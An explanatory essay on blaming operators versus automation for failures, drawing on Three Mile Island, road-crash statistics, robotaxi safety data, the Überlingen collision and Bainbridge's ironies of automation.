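# Blaming the human operator or blaming the automation: two explanations of failure in automated systems and what policy makes of them

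## Operators, automation and the two explanations of failure

When a partly automated system fails while a person is in charge of it, people tend to explain the failure in one of two ways. Some say the person made a mistake, while others say the system misled the person or left them with too little information or control to step in. This disagreement comes up after aircraft accidents, crashes of partly automated cars and, more recently, harms involving chatbots. It matters because each explanation tends to lead to a different remedy. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a standard case because people who agreed on most of the facts still disagreed about which explanation was right.

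### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, maintenance workers at the plant's second reactor were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it jammed open, and cooling water began to drain through it.

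The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported later in 1979 on what the operators could see. The control room had an indicator light for the valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut and did not heed other signs of a leak, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

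Meanwhile, an emergency system had automatically started injecting water into the reactor at high pressure. The operators had learned to hold the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a set level, and they worried that the whole circuit was filling up, so they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But the reactor was losing water, and much of the core lay uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone.

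Newspapers quickly blamed the operators. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", quoted in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of how blame falls on the people nearest to an automated system. The Associated Press later ran "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident" above a story that mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

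Kemeny's commission wrote much more about the control room. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Instruments displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but none showed directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms while designing it but never resolved the problem. A control room operator had complained to his superiors after an incident in April 1978, but the utility corrected nothing.

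The report of the President's Commission can be quoted in support of either explanation. The commission agreed that the accident would have stayed a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, and it called their actions the major factor that made the accident serious. But it added that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident", which it identified as deficient training, confusing procedures, the failure to learn from earlier incidents and the design of the control room. Given these problems, the members wrote, an accident like this one "was eventually inevitable".

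Both explanations pass the usual test for a cause, which is whether the harm would still have happened without it. The core would have survived if the operators had not cut the injection, and without the misleading light they would probably have noticed the open valve and closed the block valve that could have stopped the leak. The first claim is firmer. The commission was categorical about the injection, but it concluded only that a few inexpensive improvements to the control room could have made the accident significantly easier to manage. Someone asking what would most surely have saved the reactor that morning will therefore look to the operators, while someone asking why trained people did the wrong thing will look to the panel, the procedures and the training.

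In September 1977 the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also interfered with the injection, apparently because they too relied on the rising water level. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, the leak lasted about 20 minutes and nothing serious followed. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged in a memorandum that operators receive clear instructions for such an event, but no new instructions resulted.

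Davis-Besse is good evidence that the crew at Three Mile Island was not unusually careless, since a different crew had earlier made much the same error on much the same cues. But it does not show how to prevent the error. If trained crews tend to misread a rising water level, some engineers will conclude that the display and the training must improve, and others that nobody should be able to turn down the injection by hand.

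### The two explanations and their remedies

Under the operator explanation, a failure happened because the operator erred or misused the system, and the usual remedy is to automate more of the task. Under the automation explanation, the automation caused the failure, either directly or by affecting the operator's ability to act, and the usual remedy is less automation or rules that keep a person in control.

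The operator explanation covers only errors by the person at the controls, so it is narrower than the phrase "human error" suggests. Human error also includes the errors of designers, managers and regulators, who made their own at Three Mile Island. Elish calls operators "moral crumple zones" when they take the blame for a system over which they had little control.

Some writers reject the choice between blaming the operator and blaming the automation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on the engineering discipline of systems safety to argue that many accidents have no single root cause in a broken component or an operator's mistake, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The Kemeny commission's preference for a better control room fits this view, because a clearer panel does not change how automated a plant is.

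### Automation, operators and supervisory control

Automation is a device or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. This definition goes back to a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) still uses it. It is broad enough to cover the emergency injection at Three Mile Island, an autopilot, a spelling checker and a chatbot that drafts a legal brief.

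The 2000 paper also ranks automation on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out an action if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a fixed time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Much of the argument about keeping "a human in the loop" concerns the middle of this scale, where the person still has the formal power to intervene but may have little time or information to do so.

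An operator is the person who uses or supervises the system when it fails, such as a pilot, a driver, an air traffic controller or the user of a chatbot. The company that owns the system is not an operator in this sense, although nuclear and aviation law sometimes use the word for it.

Operators of automated systems often do work called supervisory control. The computer directly controls the process from moment to moment, while the operator plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary and learns from the experience. When designers automate everything they can, the operator is left with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate, and those tasks become more critical. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

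Engineers and regulators use a separate scale for cars. The standards body SAE International defines its six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The descriptions below follow *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
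|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives and monitors |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or accelerates and brakes | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, and may ask the person to take over | Stays available to take over |
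| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within limited areas | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

In discussions of crashes, "driver assistance" usually means Level 2, although SAE gives that name to Level 1. A Level 2 car can follow a lane and keep its distance for miles, but the driver must supervise it the whole time. A plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, gives the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". According to NHTSA, even the highest level of automation available to consumers requires the driver's undivided attention.

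The levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, which SAE explicitly distinguishes from actual performance. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A car's level therefore establishes who was supposed to be watching. It doesn't establish whether people can keep up that kind of watching for hours, which is what the two explanations disagree about.

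### Four questions about a failure

Arguments about a failure often run together four questions. What caused it? Who is to blame? Who must pay? What should change?

Suppose a courier drives a van with a Level 2 system that stops steering, without a sound, when the lane markings fade. The courier's manager requires a reply to every message within a minute. The courier looks down at a message for four seconds, the markings fade, and the van drifts into a parked car.

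The glance and the silent loss of steering together caused the collision. If either had not happened, the van would have stayed in its lane. The courier deserves some blame, but a fair-minded colleague might put most of it on the manager, who was nowhere near the road. The employer or its insurer will probably pay, because many legal systems make employers liable for their staff's careless driving even when the employer did nothing wrong. Even if a court decides that the van's manufacturer owes nothing, the most useful change may be to add a loud chime when the steering stops, because a chime is cheap and would protect every van with the same system.

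The most common mistake is to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the last. "The driver caused it, so replace the driver" needs the further premise that replacing the driver would prevent more harm, at an acceptable cost, than the other changes on offer. Even if the driver was reckless, for example, the car may still need a seat belt. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* exposed a similar gap in the car industry's reasoning. As Kroll and colleagues recount, the industry had blamed crashes on reckless individual drivers, and Nader replied that responsibility for safety was spread across society, including carmakers.

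Different bodies dealt with different questions about the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission traced the faults in training, procedures and control room design to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could run again. The largest item was replacement electricity, at $678 million to $1.13 billion. A finding about an indicator light could not determine who had to bear that cost. BTW Media, a technology news site, notes other legal proceedings, each with its own scope: a criminal plea by the company over its reporting of leak tests before the accident, litigation over restarting the plant, and suits over radiation. None of these gave a general verdict on whether the operators or the plant were at fault.

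### Three meanings of misuse

The word "misuse" causes similar trouble, because specialists in different fields mean different things by it.

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, the term "misuse" comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished it from use, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead the operator to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse is a fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

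False alarms commonly lead to disuse. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also goes off in 1 percent of the hours without one. Over 1,000 hours, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times when there is no fault. An operator who learns to ignore an alarm that is right about one time in eleven is responding sensibly, but will also miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who balance false alarms against missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

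The operators at Three Mile Island arguably committed both misuse, by relying too much on the indicator light, and disuse, by overriding an injection system that was working correctly. The control room design behind both errors looks like what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call abuse, which they hold can promote both misuse and disuse. A finding that the operator relied too much on a system therefore does not settle whether the design encouraged that reliance.

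Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance on language models as misuse in this sense and stress that it is typically unintentional. They give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the idea to the model itself and examines whether a language model that audits software relies too much on the assurances of its own tools.

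In product law, misuse means use outside the maker's intended purpose. Someone who stands on a dining chair to change a light bulb is misusing the chair. But any chair maker can foresee this and may have to design for it.

In a contract, misuse means breaking the terms of use, but the word can also mean over-relying on a product. A twelve-year-old who signs up for a chatbot with a minimum age of thirteen breaks the terms even if he checks its answers carefully. An adult who follows the same chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine may over-rely on it without breaking any term. If the company says a user "misused" its product, the word could describe either of them, but only the adult's case raises the question of whether the chatbot's design encouraged the over-reliance.

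## The argument from human error to more automation

The argument that leads from an operator's mistake to more automation has four premises, although people who use it often state only the first:

1. Most failures involve an error by the operator.
2. Without that error, the failure would not have happened.
3. A machine doing the task would not make that error.
4. The machine would not add as many failures of its own.

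If all four claims are true, automating the task will reduce the number of failures, and the argument's conclusion is that designers should automate it. Researchers can check the claims about past errors against accident records, but the claims about the machine are harder to test because often nobody has built it yet or run it for long.

### The 94 percent figure

The best-known evidence that most failures involve human error is the claim that drivers cause 94 percent of road crashes. It comes from a survey in which NHTSA sent researchers to crash scenes across the United States between July 2005 and December 2007. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that, in a sample of 5,470 crashes weighted to represent about 2.2 million, the researchers assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 percent of cases, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather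 in another 2 percent. They could not determine it in the rest.

The full report to Congress, NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), explains how the researchers chose a critical reason. They treated each crash as a chain of events and first identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car running off the edge of the road. Then they looked for the immediate reason for that event, which was often the last failure in the chain. They normally recorded only one reason per crash. They listed associated factors, such as worn tires, rain and fatigue, separately, without judging whether any had contributed.

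In one of the report's examples, a pickup driver tried to pass a minivan on a wet, curving highway, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tires had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left, and she said she had felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers listed the tires as an associated factor and gave driving too fast for heavy rain as the critical reason. In another example, headlight glare obscured a driver's view of an oncoming car as she turned left, and the researchers again gave a driver error, misjudging the gap, as the critical reason. They did assign a crash to the road when a driver looking for a stop sign drove into an intersection where leaves and branches completely covered the sign.

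A method that attributes a crash to the last failure before it will usually attribute it to the driver, because the driver is usually the last person who could have acted. It will rarely attribute the crash to the vehicle, especially since the researchers mostly inspected vehicles from the outside. They could see a bald tire but would probably have missed a fault inside the steering.

NHTSA cautioned in its 2015 summary of the survey that a critical reason establishes neither what caused a crash nor who was at fault. But in the foreword to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 federal policy on self-driving cars, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao wrote that human error was the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes, and that automated driving could address the "root cause". The survey covered mostly nonfatal crashes, and fewer than 1 percent of the drivers died. To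 be included, a crash had to happen between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had to go to the scene, and at least one car or light truck had to need towing. Vice reported that NHTSA's website also used the 94 percent figure, calling it the "one critical and tragic fact" in which the potential of automated vehicles to save lives was "rooted".

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy called the website's use of the number dangerous. She chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports her main objection, that the number relieves everybody but drivers of responsibility for safety, including the Department of Transportation. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022).

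The survey still supports the weaker claim, made by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2013) in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, that human error causes some 90 percent of crashes "at least in part". The pickup driver would probably have kept control at a lower speed, so her error passes the test in the second premise. But she might also have kept control with good tires, which cost much less than a self-driving car. Even if human error contributes to a high share of crashes, either remedy could be the better one.

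Other industries quote similar numbers. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, report that people commonly attribute 50 to 90 percent of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. They add that the label "human error" tends to obscure how systems fail.

### Counting every cause

The share of human error falls considerably when the count includes every cause that investigators named. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson counted the causes given in 114 full NTSB reports, published between 1996 and 2004, on air, rail, road, sea, pipeline and hazardous-materials accidents. Working separately, they split each official finding into causes and contributing factors, then sorted these into groups. "Individuals" covers errors by operators and maintenance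 workers, and "organizations" covers failures by companies and regulators. The ranges below show where their counts differed.

| Group | Share of all causes named | Share of reports naming at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 31–32% | 59–67% |
| Organizations | 49–50% | 77–83% |
| Equipment, including design | 16–17% | 41–46% |
| Other | 2–3% | 8–11% |

Only 15 or 16 of the reports named an individual's error without naming an organizational failure, while 33 or 40 named an organizational failure without naming an individual's error. Holloway and Johnson concluded that people should be skeptical of claims that replacing human operators would by itself cut accident rates substantially.

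The count doesn't quite support that conclusion. Around 60 percent of the reports named an individual's error, and some accidents require both that error and an organizational failure. In one, a bus driver who had not rested fell asleep at the wheel, and the NTSB also cited poor oversight by his employer and its parent company. A machine that doesn't sleep would have prevented that crash however badly the company supervised its drivers, though such a company might not have maintained the machine properly. The count does establish that other remedies were usually available.

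The two sets of figures also come from different kinds of investigation. The NTSB writes full reports on major accidents and has time to go through a company's records. A researcher at the roadside has to choose one reason for a collision between two cars, and is much less likely to find out that an employer had set impossible delivery times.

### What a machine would get right and wrong

A machine might make some of the same errors that people make. About 41 percent of the driver-related critical reasons in NHTSA's survey were failures to notice something, through distraction or not looking properly, and another 7 percent were mostly drivers falling asleep. Working cameras and radars should do better on both. But 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast, and a self-driving car will avoid speeding only if its maker prevents it.

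The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, estimated in 2020 that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes, since the rest involved mistakes that the cars were no better equipped to handle than people. According to the technology news site Fudzilla, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers responded that, by its reading of the same calculation, the cars could avoid 72 percent of crashes if they also avoided speeding and breaking traffic laws. The two groups disagreed largely about how companies would choose to program the cars, which no one could determine from crash records from the 2000s.

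Automation also adds failures of its own. Smith notes that it shifts some error from the driver to the designer, as the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 later showed. Operators also prevent some failures, and automation removes that benefit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers in a city have 100 crashes a year, 94 of which involve human error, and that machines then replace all the drivers. The machines prevent 80 of the 94 crashes and none of the other 6. They also cause 10 crashes of a new kind, for instance by braking hard for a shadow. The city now has 14 + 6 + 10 = 30 crashes a year instead of 100, which looks like an excellent result.

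But suppose the drivers had also been preventing 500 crashes a year by noticing things like a mattress on the road, a traffic light stuck on green or a police officer waving them away from a flooded underpass. Nobody counted these because there was no crash to record. If the machine handles 95 percent of these situations, the other 25 become crashes and the yearly total is 55. If it handles 86 percent, 70 become crashes and the total is back to 100. If the drivers had been preventing 5,000 crashes a year, the machine would have to handle 98.6 percent of those situations to keep the total at 100.

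The share of crashes involving human error is 94 percent in every version of this example, so the city cannot use that share to decide whether to buy the machine. A person kept as a backup would still catch some hazards, at least until their skills faded from lack of use. A better test is to compare total failures per mile or per flight with and without the automation, because the total includes both the machine's own errors and the hazards that a person would have caught.

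### Automation that takes over at the last moment

The clearest successes involve systems that leave the operator in charge until an accident is seconds away. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way it is pointing, concentrate too hard on a target or black out in a tight turn. The system constantly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control.

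During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his jet went into a dive. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive while his instructor was calling on the radio for him to recover. By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

This is strong evidence even though the numbers are small. An unconscious pilot cannot pull up, so there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. The designers also worried about adding failures, so they ranked doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and avoiding a collision third. Pilots still do nearly all the flying, so they can still catch whatever they caught before. The task is also unusually easy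 to automate, because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move.

US railroads have a similar system, called positive train control. It tracks the train's position and speed, warns the engineer of a coming signal or speed limit, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that text messages had distracted the engineer, and it listed the absence of positive train control as a contributing factor. Within weeks of the crash, Congress made the system mandatory on lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railroads finished installing the system at the end of 2020, on about 57,500 miles of track.

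The NTSB counted more than 150 accidents since 1969, with about 300 deaths, that positive train control could have prevented. It reached this count by judging each accident, not by measuring a fall in the accident rate. Such a fall would take years to detect because there were only about three of these accidents a year.

When the federal railroad regulator wrote the rules for positive train control, it estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The system also does little to prevent deaths at road crossings or among people walking on the tracks, which make up most deaths on US railroads. Positive train control may therefore satisfy all four premises and still be a poor way to spend a safety budget, so the argument needs a further premise about cost.

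### Accident rates by generation of airliner

Airliner data come closer to the total needed in the invented example. Airbus publishes fatal accident rates for four generations of jets. The first were the early jets of the 1950s, and the second had better autopilots and instruments. The third, from about 1980, added electronic displays, navigation computers and, later, terrain warnings. In the fourth, from 1988, computers interpret the pilot's commands and prevent maneuvers that would stall or overstress the aircraft. The rate has fallen from roughly 3 fatal accidents per million flights for the first generation to roughly 0.1 per million for the fourth.

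Not all of that thirtyfold improvement is due to automation. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, radar coverage and weather forecasts improved, and airlines changed how they trained crews. Comparing third- and fourth-generation aircraft over the same years accounts for some of these changes, and the fourth generation still does better, particularly in accidents where the crew loses control of the aircraft. But the airlines that can afford the newest aircraft may also have the best maintenance and training, and Airbus, which introduced these controls to airliners with the A320, is not neutral. Terrain warnings also complicate the argument for more automation, because they give pilots better information but leave the flying to them.

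Airliners are therefore good evidence that extensive automation is compatible with very low accident rates. They are weaker evidence for removing pilots, since all these generations of aircraft flew with at least two.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a harder test, because nobody in the car can take over. *Safety Impact*, a data page from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The second figure means about 3 serious or fatal crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

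The results differ a lot by type of crash. These are some of Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. It gives similar evidence on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, where a car that monitors the road constantly should have an advantage.

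Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, and they make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit a Waymo from behind, since Waymos rear-end other vehicles far less often than human drivers do. But some may happen because the Waymo braked where a person would not have. Those crashes would belong among the failures that automation adds, even though an insurer would normally blame the driver behind.

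Waymo did this analysis itself, although the crash reports are public and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. In July 2026, IIHS published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kind that people typically report to the police. The study used 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that injury crashes were 81 percent lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction in crashes is about twice what IIHS forecast in 2020 for self-driving cars, though that forecast covered privately owned cars on all kinds of roads.

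The most common objection is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and drivers of old cars with few safety features. Streetsblog (2026), which covers street safety, accepted that Waymo had beaten the human standard but called that standard far too low. The point about old cars can be checked, because an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, also compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the newest cars and 92 percent fewer than the driving population as a whole. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

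Nobody can yet make the same check for sober, alert drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. Waymo acknowledges this gap, which matters less to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a typical driver than to a government choosing between robotaxis and, say, devices that stop drunk people from starting a car.

Uneven reporting also complicates the comparison. Waymo has to report even minor contact, while many human drivers never report their crashes. For its injury comparison, the company therefore raises the human rate, using a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. That share may differ in the cities where Waymo operates, but even without the correction, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

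Other factors limit how widely the results apply. Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This may partly explain the overall injury rate, but it cannot explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians. The cars also keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026), and they can get guidance from remote staff, so the results reflect the whole service and not just the software.

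The results for single cities are less certain. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. Differences in what people report to the police may partly explain the San Francisco figure, and AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* attributes the Austin result partly to the small sample. The institute judged only 22 percent of the 736 Waymo crashes on file serious enough for a police report, which leaves few for each of the four cities.

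Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so at the national rate one would expect only about three over Waymo's entire distance.

None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries on city streets. For that task and that company, the data support the claim that the machine avoids more failures than it adds, even counting any hazards that drivers used to catch without anyone noticing. The data do not support this claim for systems that steer while a person supervises. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that, according to the NTSB, those systems do not improve safety.

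### When the controller and the machine disagree

When a person and a machine can both give instructions, someone has to decide in advance which one to follow. Until 2002, aviation had no consistent rule on this for collision avoidance.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing and a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying many schoolchildren were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich who was handling both planes was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of his conflict warning system. Less than a minute before the collision he noticed the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

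Seconds later the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment, TCAS, issued the opposite instruction. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their TCAS units exchange data so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. That night TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided just below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

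The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if neither aircraft had carried it, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, who could not see its instructions.

The German investigators cited the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. But they also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic control company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an addition to air traffic control, which makes it hard to call the crew careless for obeying the controller. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had come very close to colliding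 after a similar conflict between TCAS and a controller's instructions.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never maneuver in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

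There are good reasons for TCAS to take priority over the controller here. In the last half minute before a possible collision, TCAS has fresher information than a controller's radar screen, and it coordinates both aircraft, while a controller can speak to only one crew at a time. It also has authority over only one decision, for less than a minute, and the controller directs the traffic before and after. In most airliners the pilots still fly the maneuver by hand, so the new rule changed which instruction they follow when the two differ, without automating anything further.

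## The argument from automation failure to more human control

A crew that gets a TCAS instruction to climb usually has to fly the climb by hand, so the rule that followed the Überlingen collision works only if pilots can still do that well. The argument for more human control starts from the worry that automation gradually takes such abilities away. It runs as follows:

1. Automation turns the operator from someone who does a task into someone who watches it.
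2. People who only watch lose track of what the system is doing and, over months and years, lose skill.
3. They then have to take over at the hardest moments, because those are the ones the automation cannot handle.
4. Giving tasks back to them would restore the awareness and skill they have lost.

People who blame the automation conclude that designers should automate less, or that the law should keep a person at work on the task. Laws that require human oversight of AI at least assume that the person can still step in.

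Few people dispute that automation changes the operator's job, and there is fairly good evidence that it erodes awareness and some skills. Researchers know much less about whether giving tasks back to operators would restore them, and a policy of less automation depends on whether it would.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of the argument is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge began with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. One of the two ironies she saw in this is that designers make errors too, and these become operating problems. Few figures on such errors were public, she wrote, because people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish. The indicator light at Three Mile Island is a good example,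 since a decision about its wiring misled a control room crew years later.

The other irony is that designers leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or fit together.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Because the skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice. The operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. And since people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

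Taking over also requires knowing how the plant works and what it is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time. Later writers describe operators as "out of the loop" when they no longer follow what the system is doing and so cannot take over well. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand and relied on that experience, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never have it.

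Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The company also probably installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, who is now expected to check them.

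Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A thermostat will keep a house warm while a window is open, and the family may not notice it until a night so cold that the boiler can't keep up.

Bainbridge's remedies kept automation and in some cases required it. She wrote that a system should shut itself down if shutdown is simple and cheap, and that the response must be automatic if a failure develops within seconds. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on simulators if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene.

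### What operators lose

Later experiments support Bainbridge's doubts about how well people can monitor automation. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Researchers call this reduced checking of a system that usually works "automation complacency". The term is a little unfair, since people with three tasks have good reason to spend less time on the one that seems to need the least attention.

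The evidence on skill is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and supplied a copilot who carried out orders but offered no advice.

The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Yet with both off, they strayed from their course on only 1 of 48 assignments during the arrival. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 48, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the differences during this phase were not statistically significant.

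The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand flying. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next, only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all still knew how to tune in the old radio beacons, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

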